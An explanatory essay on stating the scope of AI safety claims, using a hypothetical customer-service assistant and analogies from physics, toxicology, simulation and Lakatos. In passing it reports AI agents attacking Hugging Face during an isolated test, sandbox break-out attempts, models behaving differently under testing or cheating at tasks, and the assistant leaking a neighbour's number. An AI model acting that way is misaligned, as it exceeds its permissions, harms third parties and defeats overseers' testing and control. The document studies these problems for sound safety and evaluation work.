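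The link between loss and capability is much firmer when the training data stay the same. According to the 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues, models trained on the same data to equal loss have similar capabilities even if their designs differ. Changing the data breaks the link. Neither paper examined propensities, so the maker can't get a curve for disclosures from either.

### Why an old claim held

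Relativity also explains Newton's success, because the terms missing from his equations are tiny at low speeds. Developers rarely have such an explanation for a model. If an assistant that protected private details in test chats leaks them through a tool, its developers learn that their claim was too broad, but not why it held in the tests. If they narrow the claim to "chats without tools", they are guessing where the boundary lies. An assistant that only declines requests for private details could leak them without being asked, even in a chat without tools.

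Theories of this explanatory kind exist for the training of neural networks. During training, gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss. If the loss near its minimum is shaped like a bowl with curvature λ, each step of size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. When λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, and training should diverge. In experiments with real networks, the curvature rose to about 2/η and then stayed there while training continued. As Simon and colleagues recount, later work explained this by accounting for how the real loss surface differs from a simple bowl. The newer theory keeps the limit of 2/η and explains why training can cross it without diverging.

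According to the same survey, researchers do not know why loss follows a power law, and they cannot reliably predict the exponents from the data and the network's design. Simon and colleagues compare the study of training to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its personality and goals to psychology. Developers' claims about safety mostly fall in the psychological part, which is furthest from the part with exact limits.

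Interpretability, the study of internal mechanisms, might close some of that gap. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses known mechanisms to predict when a model's answers will be correct. In one task, the model must say whether a price lies between two bounds. The researchers locate the internal activity that represents a key step in the calculation, then copy that activity from a new question into the model while it processes other questions they have already checked. If the model keeps giving the answer it gave to the new question, that answer probably came from the right calculation rather than from an incidental feature of the wording.

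The test questions had unusual values or changes to details that should not matter, such as a lira sign in place of the dollar sign, and the model made more mistakes on them. Across five tasks, the method ranked correct answers above wrong ones on these questions better than earlier methods did, improving the standard score by 13.84% on average.

This resembles measuring an electron's speed before relying on Newton's formula, because the researchers check a condition for success without knowing whether the answer is right. But they chose tasks that have definite correct answers and whose mechanisms other researchers had already worked out at least in part. Specifying how an assistant respects someone's privacy would be far harder than specifying how it compares prices. Simon and colleagues describe interpretability as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement.

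### The theory inside a benchmark

Physicists state the limits of Newtonian mechanics in terms of speed because relativity shows that speed is what matters. A benchmark's designer also has to choose what matters, often without a stated theory to justify the choice. *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) argues that every benchmark rests on theoretical commitments, because its designer has to decide what would count as evidence that a capability is present or absent. One common commitment is the "transferability assumption" that success on the benchmark justifies a conclusion about the broader capability.

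According to Kalaitzidis, when researchers leave this assumption unexamined, they build systems to do well on the benchmark and come to understand the capability as whatever scores well on it. In Goodhart's law, a measure under pressure drifts away from a fixed target, but here the target moves too. For example, if the whole industry measured data protection by counting refusals in chat, buyers might start to use "protects data" to mean "refuses in chat". Leaks through tools would then no longer count against the claim that a system protects data, just as no failed prediction could count against one of Heisenberg's closed theories.

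Kalaitzidis proposes deriving tests from the claimed capability. A benchmark fails if a system without the claimed mechanism can pass it, or if it cannot single out a system that has the mechanism. Kalaitzidis applies this standard to a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for machines that learn autonomously. They would compare how many attempts a system and a person need to learn a new task, and count the hours of exposure the system needs to reach a child's level of language. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could match the human figures by optimising on data alone, without adjusting to feedback from its surroundings. A better test would interrupt the feedback. A system that depends on it should then adapt less well, while one relying on earlier training should hardly change.

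The argument rests on one worked example, without experiments. Kalaitzidis accepts that the derived tests would need validation, and that researchers should reject the approach if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions just as well. On that second point, Huang and colleagues' results give some support to looking for mechanisms.

However, requiring a mechanism is too strict for many claims. If an assistant keeps a customer's address private, the customer has no reason to care how. The mechanism matters when the maker extends the claim to untested settings. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) also locates the difficulty in the inferences people draw from benchmarks and how well they justify them. More abstract inferences have to meet stronger conditions. A designer can also make a benchmark's theory explicit without persuading everyone to accept it. *Theory Trace Card* (2026)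 is a reporting format meant to do this for tests of models' social abilities.

A developer's claim is therefore an empirical generalisation, but the developer has also chosen the terms in which to generalise. A limit such as "English chats of one message" may be precise but unrelated to what makes the assistant leak.

### Limits without a deeper theory

Engineers often use limits that they found by experiment and cannot derive. Simon and colleagues point out that the laws of Boyle, Hooke and Ohm began as observed regularities. They also discuss the Reynolds number, which predicts whether a fluid in a pipe will flow smoothly or become turbulent:

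Re = ρvD/μ

Here ρ is the fluid's density, v its speed, D the pipe's diameter and μ the fluid's viscosity. Flow in a pipe is usually smooth when the Reynolds number is below about 2,300. Water moving at 10 centimetres per second through a pipe 2 centimetres wide has a Reynolds number of about 2,000, so it should flow smoothly. At the same speed in a pipe twice as wide, the number doubles and the flow will probably be turbulent. An engineer can work this out for a pipe that nobody has built, without solving the equations of turbulence.

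Developers do not need to wait for a theory of language models either, but they would have to find where the behaviour fails. The engineers' limits were trustworthy because experimenters had found the threshold of 2,300 by observing both smooth and turbulent flow. The maker has observed no disclosures, so its tests have not shown where the behaviour stops. It could make the chats steadily harder, with more records, more tools and more persistent customers, until the assistant fails, and then limit its claims to chats well below that difficulty.

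Even then, the maker would have no equivalent of the Reynolds number, which engineers use to tell when flows in two different pipes are equivalent. The maker could not tell how many extra records are as dangerous as one extra tool, so a limit found by adding records would not protect it against the danger from a new tool.

### New theories and new models

Electrons also stay the same from one experiment to the next, whereas developers keep changing their AI models and the software around them. *Trans Humeanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that induction works well only on things that change slowly. Counting white swans would teach us little if swans evolved into a new species during the count. The post concludes that findings about AI safety hold only for a limited time.

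An evaluation result for a single version of a model can hold indefinitely if the settings and surroundings stay the same, because a saved copy of the model's parameters does not change. The result becomes less useful when the developer moves the product to another version. In physics, by contrast, the planets kept moving as before when Einstein's theory replaced Newton's. An AI developer can replace the theory of how a model behaves, the model itself, or both, and an old result has a different status in each case.

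Suppose first that the model stays the same. The maker believed that the assistant protects data, but new tests show that it copies neighbours' addresses into courier forms. A researcher proposes instead that it declines when someone asks for another person's details. Post's correspondence principle applies here much as it does in physics. The new account has to fit the 1,000 clean chats, because the same model produced them. If customers in those chats always asked for the details outright, the new account fits and also explains why the old one seemed right. The proposal that the assistant discloses whatever it can reach would not fit those chats.

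A new account has to reproduce only the confirmed results, under the conditions that produced them. If the assistant had recognised that it was being tested, the new account would have to predict replies without disclosures in tests, but not on the website. If the checker had missed some disclosures, the count of zero would not be a confirmed result.

Suppose the maker installs a new model. No principle requires it to reproduce the old model's clean chats, and it could leak in its first conversation without contradicting anything known about the old model. The old results can still guide expectations, but only new tests can establish that they hold for the new model. The previous model's rates of misbehaviour guided expectations for GPT-5.4 in this way, although some rates changed considerably between the two releases. Similarity between releases is a regularity with many exceptions, so a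 developer who relies on it is making a bridging assumption.

A new scientific theory should keep every well-confirmed result of the theory it replaces. Developers can hold new models to a similar standard through regression testing, which means rerunning the old tests and holding back any version that does worse. Passing supports claims only about what those tests cover. The comparison also fails when developers want a new model to behave differently. For example, if an assistant refused to tell customers their own balances, its successor should tell them.

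Scaling laws partly connect the two cases, because each describes a whole family of models. If a developer trains a larger model on the same kind of data with well-chosen settings, the model is a new case under an existing law, much as a faster electron is a new case under an existing law of physics. Any later theory of the family would have to reproduce the losses that researchers measured for earlier models. But a new release often has different training data, further training after the main run, and new tools, any of which can take it outside the family the law describes.

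## How developers can state the domain of a claim

A developer can state the conditions its evidence covers without a theory of why the model behaves as it does. People who build cars, predict chemical toxicity or simulate spacecraft face the same task, and their methods suggest what a claim about an AI system should contain.

### Limits in driving, toxicology and simulation

The operational design domain of an automated car is the set of operating conditions in which its designers intend it to work properly. California's 2023 permit for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, for example, allowed the car to drive itself on certain highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour. The permit excluded city streets, construction zones, and heavy rain or fog. The car can check most of these conditions with its own map, clock and sensors, and it prompts the driver to take over when they no longer hold.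 But the domain records only what the designers intended, so they still need test results to show that the car drives safely throughout it.

Toxicologists tie the limits they state more closely to evidence. Regulators sometimes accept statistical models that predict a chemical's toxicity from its structure. In 2004 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, agreed five principles for such models. The third calls for a defined applicability domain, which OECD guidance describes as the range of chemical structures and responses within which the model predicts with a given reliability.

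Suppose a model predicts how poisonous a chemical is to fish from a single number x, which measures (on a logarithmic scale) how much better the chemical dissolves in fat than in water. Toxicologists often use a quantity called leverage to measure how far a new chemical lies from those used to fit the model:

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

Here n is the number of chemicals in the fit, xⱼ are their input values and x̄ is the average of those values. A common rule for a model with one input is to distrust a prediction when h exceeds 6/n. If the fit used 50 chemicals whose input values average 3, and the squared differences from that average sum to 110, the cut-off is 0.12 and the applicability domain runs from about −0.3 to 6.3.

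Acrolein, an irritant found in smoke, has an x of about 0, so it falls inside the domain. But it is thousands of times more poisonous to fish than its solubility suggests because, unlike most of the chemicals in such a model, it reacts with proteins. Toxicologists therefore also ask whether a new chemical acts by the same mechanism as those in the model. The maker of the customer-service assistant has the same problem when a chat matches the test chats in length, language and topic, but the assistant handles a private detail that nobody has asked for.

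Engineers who simulate physical systems distinguish the validation domain, the conditions in which they have compared the simulation with experiments, from the application domain, the conditions in which they use its predictions. For an AI system, these correspond to the tested domain and the domain of use. The application domain may lie inside the validation domain, partly overlap it or lie entirely outside it.

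In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers estimated the damage to the heat-resistant tiles with a model called Crater, whose test data came from pieces of foam hundreds of times smaller. Crater predicted that the foam could have gone through the tiles. The engineers noted that the impact was far outside the test data but discounted the prediction because Crater had tended to overestimate damage. Columbia broke up on re-entry, killing its crew of seven.

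The fatal hole was in the front edge of the wing, which engineers had assessed with a different model, so a better estimate from Crater would not have revealed it. Their reasoning about the tiles was still unsound. They correctly described the gap between the two domains, but then assumed that Crater would overestimate the damage from a large piece of foam as it did for a small one. Stating a limit is of little use if decision-makers then ignore it.

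### Khlaaf's categories for AI systems

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending operational design domains to AI systems in general. She argues that most audits examine a system's general properties without specifying where it will operate. This would be inadequate for an automated car, since one that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city roads or in a storm.

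Her basic domain has five categories, which developers can extend. The last column of the table applies them to one hazard, in which the customer-service assistant copies a neighbour's address into a courier form.

| Category | What it covers | Entry for the courier form |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | 17 fields, such as health, law and commerce | Commerce |
| Users and agents | People who use, build, label data for or oversee the system, and people whom its data describe | The customer and the neighbour |
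| Vector | The part of the system through which harm can arise, such as training data, the model or an interface | The interface to the courier company |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, race and others | None in particular |
| Assets | Data, computers, money, staff and others | Customer records |

Assessors go through the categories for each application and look for hazards that arise when categories combine. They rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, add safeguards, and rate it again until no unacceptable risk remains. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the training images for a skin-cancer classifier under-represent some groups. The application is health, the vector is training data, the characteristic is race, and the likely harm is a missed cancer.

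Khlaaf's categories are a good way to find hazards that a test designer might overlook, but they are less suited to stating limits. A buyer cannot tell from the word "commerce" how long a chat can be or how many accounts the assistant can open. Khlaaf also leaves estimating likelihoods outside the scope of her paper, because the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns, not what it learns. A developer who adopts her categories therefore still needs test results and bridging assumptions to say how often a hazard will occur.

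Khlaaf also points out that AI researchers often call a system safe if it does what its designers intended, but in safety engineering a system can cause harm by meeting its specification. An automated car may be required to get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force other road users to speed up, brake or swerve beyond a stated limit. By the same reasoning, the maker's claim should define a disclosure by who receives the data. If the maker claimed only that the assistant follows company policy, the claim could be true even if the policy required the assistant to send neighbours' addresses to couriers.

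### Systems with no bounded use

A general-purpose model seems to have no operating conditions to list, because people use the same chatbot to plan holidays, write software and ask about their symptoms. A list that covered all these uses would exclude almost nothing.

Khlaaf replies that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no one certifies "vehicles" for every purpose. She thinks insisting on evaluating general models for all conceivable tasks first would be unproductive, and wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use. This approach suits the customer-service assistant well, because its maker knows the website, the tools and roughly who the customers are.

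Making separate claims for each deployment works less well for the company that trained the underlying model, which may sell access to thousands of businesses whose uses it cannot foresee. Some of its claims also have to cover uses it does not intend. If it states that a model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, a list of approved deployments is irrelevant, because the claim has to hold for any prompt and any tools that a malicious user might supply. Claims for each deployment can cover much of what customers want to know, but they cannot replace upper bounds on dangerous capabilities.

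Software can also keep a system inside its domain. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) define an operational design domain for agents based on language models as a certified subset of the possible states of the world. These states are described by the physical surroundings, what the agent can perceive, circumstances such as the time of day, who has authorised what, and social rules such as privacy. Before the agent acts, separate software estimates the current state and checks whether it lies inside the domain. If it does, the software sets how independently the agent may act, which tools it may use and how long it may continue before a checkpoint. Otherwise, the software restricts the plan or hands control to a person.

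In their example, a carer sends a care robot to check on people in three rooms. The software blocks the visit to one room, where a clinical procedure is taking place, and lets the robot use a badly lit corridor only below a certain speed.

The customer-service website could do something similar by counting messages, restricting tools and passing some chats to staff. These limits reduce how much the maker has to predict about the assistant, but the checks themselves can fail. Suppose tests show that the assistant discloses data in at most a fraction e of its answers inside the domain, and that a fraction q of all answers fall outside it without the software noticing. Nobody has tested the assistant outside the domain, so the maker has to allow for a disclosure every time:

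overall rate ≤ (1 − q)e + q

If e is 0.1% and the language filter lets through enough Spanish messages to make q 0.1% too, the limit on the overall rate is almost 0.2%, about twice what it would be with a perfect filter.

Bensalem and colleagues combine the failure rates of successive safeguards in a similar way. If checks on the user's request, the surroundings and the action itself fail in 1%, 2% and 3% of cases, all three hold in at least 94% of cases, regardless of how the failures are related. But the paper is a proposal, and the unsolved problems it lists include estimating such rates from records that are not independent and maintaining the guarantees as conditions drift.

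In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what should have been an isolated test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that sandboxing, or isolating a model from outside systems, is not enough by itself to contain highly capable models. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. The claim that a model cannot reach the internet therefore has its own tested domain, which is the set of escape methods those teams have tried, and a later model may find others.

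### Writing a claim that people can use

Standard advice for experiments with people already covers some of what a claim should include. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that every trial state the population, task, organisational context and AI implementation for which its findings should hold, and what further evidence would support applying them more widely. A claim about how a deployed system behaves needs a few more elements, because the system and its surroundings keep changing.

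| Element | What the developer states | What "protects customer data" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | An outcome that two reviewers would score alike | Whether opening a record without showing it counts |
| Model version | The exact model and its standing instructions | Whether the claim survives an update |
| Scaffold and permissions | The tools, memory and data within reach | Whether the assistant can send data anywhere except to the customer |
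| Users | Who they are and what they are trying to do | Whether the claim covers fraudsters |
| Range of tasks | The kinds, languages and lengths of chat | Whether it covers a long chat in Spanish |
| Error and confidence | The highest failure rate the evidence allows | Whether "protects" means always or usually |
| Bridging assumptions | The premises that connect the tests to use | Why the tests bear on the website at all |
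| Known exclusions | Conditions with known failures or no tests | Whether there are any |
| Voiding events | Changes and findings that end the claim | How long it lasts |

The maker's original 1,000 chats could fill in these rows only for single messages without tools, which is not the product it sells. Suppose it now runs a better test. It draws 3,000 customer messages at random from April's English chats, taking only messages from the first 20 in a chat. It rebuilds each chat up to that message in a copy of the website with invented accounts, then lets the assistant answer with its tools connected. Reviewers read every reply and every tool call and find no disclosures. By the rule of three, the maker could then write:

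> Version 3.2 of the assistant, with the system prompt of 1 May, discloses another customer's name, contact details or orders to someone not entitled to them in at most 0.1% of its answers (95% confidence). The claim covers disclosures in replies and tool calls during the first 20 messages of English chats on the shop's website, where the assistant can look up accounts and fill in courier forms and has no other tools. It excludes attached files and people who set out to obtain someone else's data. The website passes longer chats and chats in other languages to staff. The 0.1% limit assumes that reviewers missed no disclosures, that the assistant treats invented accounts like real ones and behaves the same way when it is being tested, and that customers keep asking for the same kinds of help as in April. The claim lapses if the maker changes the model, system prompt or tools, or if a monthly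 review of 1,000 random answers finds four or more disclosures.

This rightly sounds worse than "protects customer data", since a rate of 0.1% would allow 10,000 disclosures in ten million answers. But a buyer can check or challenge each part of it. For instance, if the reviewers catch only nine in ten disclosures, the limit rises to about 0.11%, which hardly matters. The assumption about behaviour under testing could matter much more, and the buyer can ask whether anyone has audited it.

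The last condition allows for chance. If the true rate were 0.1%, a review of 1,000 answers would find one disclosure on average, and only about 2% of reviews would find four or more. A maker that withdrew the claim after a single disclosure would withdraw it in most months, even though it was true.

The exclusion of people who set out to obtain someone else's data is the weakest part of the statement. A website can count messages, but it cannot reliably distinguish fraudsters from forgetful customers, so chats with fraudsters will go ahead with no stated limit on the disclosure rate. The buyer would need another safeguard, most simply access rules in the account database. An exclusion keeps the system out of untested conditions if software can enforce it, but if nobody can, it only records that the developer takes no responsibility for what happens in them.

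### Safety cases

In safety-critical industries, developers use a safety case to argue whether a failure rate of 0.1% is acceptable, which a scope claim does not establish. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for the assistant on one shop's website would therefore not cover a bank's use of the same assistant.

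According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a developer could argue from evaluations that a model of that time was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. For a more dangerous model, the developer could argue that the safeguards work, or that the model will not use its capabilities to cause catastrophic harm.

These arguments require claims with different domains. An argument that the model lacks a capability has to cover every way of eliciting it. An argument from safeguards has to cover the attacks people will make on them, including attacks they invent later. An argument that the model will not misuse its capabilities has to cover situations the testers never staged, and it is the most vulnerable to a model that behaves differently under test. A developer that moves from the first argument to the last as its models improve therefore relies on claims that are harder to support.

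OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, but OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

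OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models that cheat at their tasks, and should track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress. They should also attack their own sandboxes using versions of the model from the current training run, keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and monitor the agents live. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that several senior managers would review each safety case and any of them could veto the run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

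Using versions from the current run is a sensible way to handle new models, since a sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain this one. But most of these guidelines describe precautions, and a developer could follow all of them without saying which behaviours it expects from the model, under what conditions and how reliably. The proposal also covers only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure the proposal would be enough but thought a developer who fully implemented it would be far ahead of current practice.

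By November 2026, OpenAI described safety cases as a process it had introduced. *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and OpenAI requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. At each stage, it judges whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access. During research it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring, because it is less certain of the model's alignment. This resembles an operational design domain that widens in steps. The model gets more access only after a review, and evidence that it is safe in a sandbox does not establish its safety on a customer's computer.

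### What developers disclose

System cards have long contained general warnings about how far their results apply. OpenAI's December 2024 card for o1 cautioned that the production model's scores could differ slightly because of final updates and the system prompt. It also described its tests of dangerous capabilities as a lower bound, since further training, longer runs or a different scaffold might reveal more capability. These warnings cover the right elements of a scope claim, but they don't include an estimate of how much a different scaffold would change a result, and a developer can use the same wording in any card.

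OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees using a model trained for long-running tasks saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The length of the tasks had taken the model outside the tested domain. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and then restored limited access.

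Anthropic took a different approach in the pilot sabotage risk report it released in October 2025. The report covered only Claude Opus 4 and the risk that the model would act on harmful aims of its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic used evidence about the model's aims, its abilities and the company's safeguards to argue that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, though not with all of the reasoning. Readers of such a report can tell which model and harm the conclusion covers, and can dispute particular premises. "Very low" is much vaguer than a stated rate, but nobody has the data on catastrophes needed to estimate one.

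The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for more explicit statements of how far evaluation results apply. Developers can follow this voluntary code, published in 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter commit to evaluations with external validity, which the code describes as results calibrated well enough to serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the evaluation environment. They can support external validity by documenting the test environment, describing how it differs from real use and testing in varied environments. They must also report the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold.

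A developer could thoroughly document large differences between test and use and still have no evidence that those differences are harmless. The safety chapter also applies only to the most advanced models and to large-scale ("systemic") risks, so it would require nothing of a shop whose assistant sometimes gives out an address.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices align with the code and with California's law on frontier AI. It covers externally deployed models, and internal deployment only in some cases, for the risk that a model evades oversight. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will revise a model's safety report if later training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk, and will consider an update at least every six months for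 its most capable models. A change of tools can therefore trigger a revision, as it should, but six months is a long time for a product whose system prompt may change every few weeks.

### The price of precision

Suppose a shop wants to buy the customer-service assistant, and its customers write long messages in two languages. A result about single English messages without tools is of little use to it, however accurate, and it has no good reason to believe a claim that covers everything. The maker can test more to cover more conditions, but the number of tests rises quickly. Adding Spanish, longer chats and attached files gives two options each for language, chat length and attachments, which makes eight combinations. A limit of 0.1% for each combination would take 24,000 clean answers instead of 3,000, and the maker would have to repeat the tests after every change that voids the claim.

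It could accept looser limits where there is less use. If the original combination accounts for 90% of answers and the other seven for 10%, the maker could test 3,000 answers from the first and 300 from each of the others. Clean results would limit the rates to 0.1% and 1%, and the overall rate to:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%

That takes 5,100 answers instead of 24,000. To be 95% confident that all eight limits hold at once, the maker would need about 1.7 times as many. A shop whose customers mostly write in Spanish could apply its own weights to the same results and would find that its limit is closer to 1%.

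Enforced limits also have drawbacks. If the website passes every long chat to staff, the shop has to employ those staff and customers have to wait. The shop may then press the maker to relax the limit before anyone has tested longer chats.

A developer that admits its assistant could disclose customer data 10,000 times in ten million answers may also lose the sale to a rival that advertises that its assistant "protects customer data", even if the first developer's product is better. Khlaaf warns that safety terms can give buyers false assurance when developers use them without the rigour they imply. A common format for claims would help, because buyers could see when a developer had left "error and confidence" blank.

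A developer could also misuse precise wording by excluding every condition in which it suspects trouble, so that no failure ever contradicts its claim. The buyer can check for this by asking what share of its own chats the claim covers and what happens to the rest. If the claim covers 60% of the chats and the assistant also handles the other 40%, the buyer has no limit for that 40%, however small the limit is for the chats the claim covers.

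## How a claim should be revised when new behaviour contradicts it

Suppose the maker still advertises that the assistant "protects customer data". A customer asks it to have a parcel left with her neighbour. The assistant opens the neighbour's own account with the shop and copies his mobile number into the courier's form. Nobody asked for the number, and he never agreed to share it. This is a counterexample, and the maker has to decide what to claim now.

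Mathematicians faced a similar decision over a formula about solid shapes. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, Lakatos (1963) turned a century of their arguments into a dialogue between a teacher and a class, and gave the real history in the footnotes.

### A formula and its exceptions

A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid with flat faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. In 1750 Leonhard Euler conjectured that the same sum gives 2 for every polyhedron:

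V − E + F = 2

In his proof, Augustin-Louis Cauchy imagined a polyhedron made of thin rubber, cut out one face and stretched the rest flat. With one face gone, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces should be 1. He then drew diagonals until every face was a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. Finally, he removed the triangles one at a time, which also leaves the total unchanged, until a single triangle remained, for which 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

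For an ordinary cube, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4, and a square picture frame gives 0.

One pupil in the dialogue wants to drop the formula. That would remove the false claim, but the class would also lose a result that holds for cubes, prisms and pyramids. Similarly, if the maker withdrew every claim it had made about customer data, it would discard 1,000 clean chats that are still good evidence about short chats without tools.

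Another pupil denies that the hollow cube is a polyhedron, and redefines the word whenever a new exception appears. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. The claim keeps its wording but covers fewer cases. In the extreme case, "polyhedron" means any solid that satisfies the formula, so no exception is possible. Ludwig Schläfli came close to this in 1852, when he said that a star-shaped solid was not a genuine polyhedron because its sum was not 2. The maker could do the same by saying that sending details to a delivery partner does not count as disclosure.

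A subtler way to defend a claim is to accept the case but redescribe it. If the faces of Schläfli's solid are twelve five-pointed stars, the sum is 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. If they are the sixty triangles that form the points of the stars, it is 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Both counts are accurate, but the defender accepts only the one that fits the claim. Similarly, the maker could say that the assistant only filled in a form and the courier's software sent the number, which may be true, but the courier still received the neighbour's number.

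It is sometimes right to reject an apparent counterexample. In 2011 the OPERA experiment seemed to detect particles travelling faster than light, which would have contradicted relativity. *The life cycle of scientific principles* (Dardashti, Fischer and Harlander, 2025) notes that the detections were false. Likewise, if an AI system appears to have leaked a neighbour's phone number, its maker should check the log and whether the neighbour had agreed to share the number. A denial is much more credible if it relies on a definition of disclosure that the maker wrote down before the incident.

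### Shrinking the claim or finding the fault

The maker could accept the counterexample and narrow the claim, which Lakatos calls exception-barring. A pupil in his dialogue who does this one exception at a time excludes solids with cavities, then solids with tunnels, and has no reason to think the list is complete. The maker would likewise exclude courier forms now and refund forms after the next leak.

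The same pupil then narrows the claim further, to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. The narrower claim may still have exceptions, and it leaves out many solids that satisfy the formula. For example, pushing one corner of an octahedron inwards makes it non-convex without changing the number of corners, edges or faces. "Protects customer data in chats without tools" has the same two weaknesses. Whatever caused the leak may also occur without tools, and the claim leaves out tasks with tools that the assistant may handle perfectly.

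The teacher goes back to the proof and asks which step failed. Nobody can stretch the picture frame flat after removing a face, so the teacher makes that step a condition of the claim. The formula now holds for polyhedra that can be stretched flat in this way. The condition also excludes the hollow cube, so nobody has to list it as an exception. A pupil then puts a small cube on top of a larger one, which gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. This solid can be stretched flat, but it has a ring-shaped face, and a diagonal across a ring does not divide it in two, so the second step of the proof needs a condition as well.

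Lakatos calls this lemma-incorporation, where a lemma is a statement that a proof relies on. It preserves the proof and explains the exceptions, but makes the claim longer. It also works only when there is a proof to check for the fault.

The maker's argument from its tests to the website falls short of proof, and its premises are bridging assumptions. Suppose that in every test chat, someone had asked for the other customer's details. The maker assumed that the assistant withheld them because they were private, but the leak suggests that the assistant may only decline requests. Once the claim is limited to requests, it becomes "The assistant withholds another customer's details when someone asks for them." This is narrower than the original claim, but it covers requests made through tools.

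The new condition has to come from the argument for the claim. One pupil offers a cylinder, which has three faces, two circular edges and no corners, so corners minus edges plus faces equals 1. The class could exclude it by requiring at least 17 edges, but that would also exclude the cube, and the number 17 has no connection with the proof. Excluding "forms added since May" from the claim about the assistant would be equally arbitrary. Lakatos's rule is to state hidden assumptions explicitly, instead of saying after a failure that everyone had understood the missing condition all along. A maker that listed its bridging assumptions before the leak can show which one failed, and readers can see that it didn't invent the assumption afterwards.

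### Ad hoc rescue and new predictions

In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that people can protect any theory from refutation. They can add a hypothesis made up for the purpose, change a definition, doubt the experimenter, or doubt the theorist's competence. Logic does not forbid any of these, so scientists have to decide not to rely on them.

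Popper accepted an added hypothesis only if it made the theory more testable, so that the theory ruled out more than before. After Michelson and Morley found no sign of the Earth's motion through the aether, George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects shrink along their direction of motion by just enough to hide the effect. Popper considered this a bad addition because it only restored agreement with the experiment. He later conceded in a note that the proposal did have testable consequences, though he still thought it less testable than relativity. He also allowed scientists to change definitions openly, provided they then re-examined the theory as if it were new.

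Applied strictly, Popper's rule against revisions that make a claim rule out less would forbid most honest corrections by the maker. "Protects customer data" rules out every disclosure, and any narrower claim rules out fewer. But the maker never had evidence for the broad claim, so giving it up is not a trick. Popper wanted bold theories because scientists learn from refuting them, whereas a shop wants a claim it can rely on.

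In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos (1970) later proposed a test that suits the maker better, because it judges a series of revisions rather than a single theory. Each revision should predict something new and unexpected, and at least some of those predictions should come true. Otherwise the series is degenerating. Astronomers who proposed Neptune to explain the orbit of Uranus predicted where to look, and observers found it there. The hidden planet suspected near Mercury was equally testable, but nobody found it. A revision that makes a new prediction can therefore be checked, but it may still be wrong.

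For developers, the test becomes a practical question: does the revised claim say where the next failure will occur, and where it will not? "Except in courier forms" does badly. It implies that refund forms are safe, but so did the original claim, and the revision gives no new reason to believe it. Two explanations of the leak do better:

| Situation | If tools cause the leaks | If the assistant only declines requests | Result so far |
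|---|---|---|---|
| Reply, details requested | No leaks | No leaks | No leaks |
| Reply, details not requested | No leaks | Leaks | Untested |
| Tool call, details requested | Leaks | No leaks | Untested |
| Tool call, details not requested | Leaks | Leaks | One leak |

Both explanations fit every result so far, but they lead to opposite predictions for the untested situations. The maker could ask the assistant to draft a note to a driver from text that happens to include a neighbour's number and, in separate chats, to email that number to someone. If the assistant leaks in a fifth of chats in any situation where it is unsafe, 20 independent chats in such a situation have about a 99% chance of including at least one leak. The results may also refute both explanations, for example if the assistant leaks in all of the untested situations.

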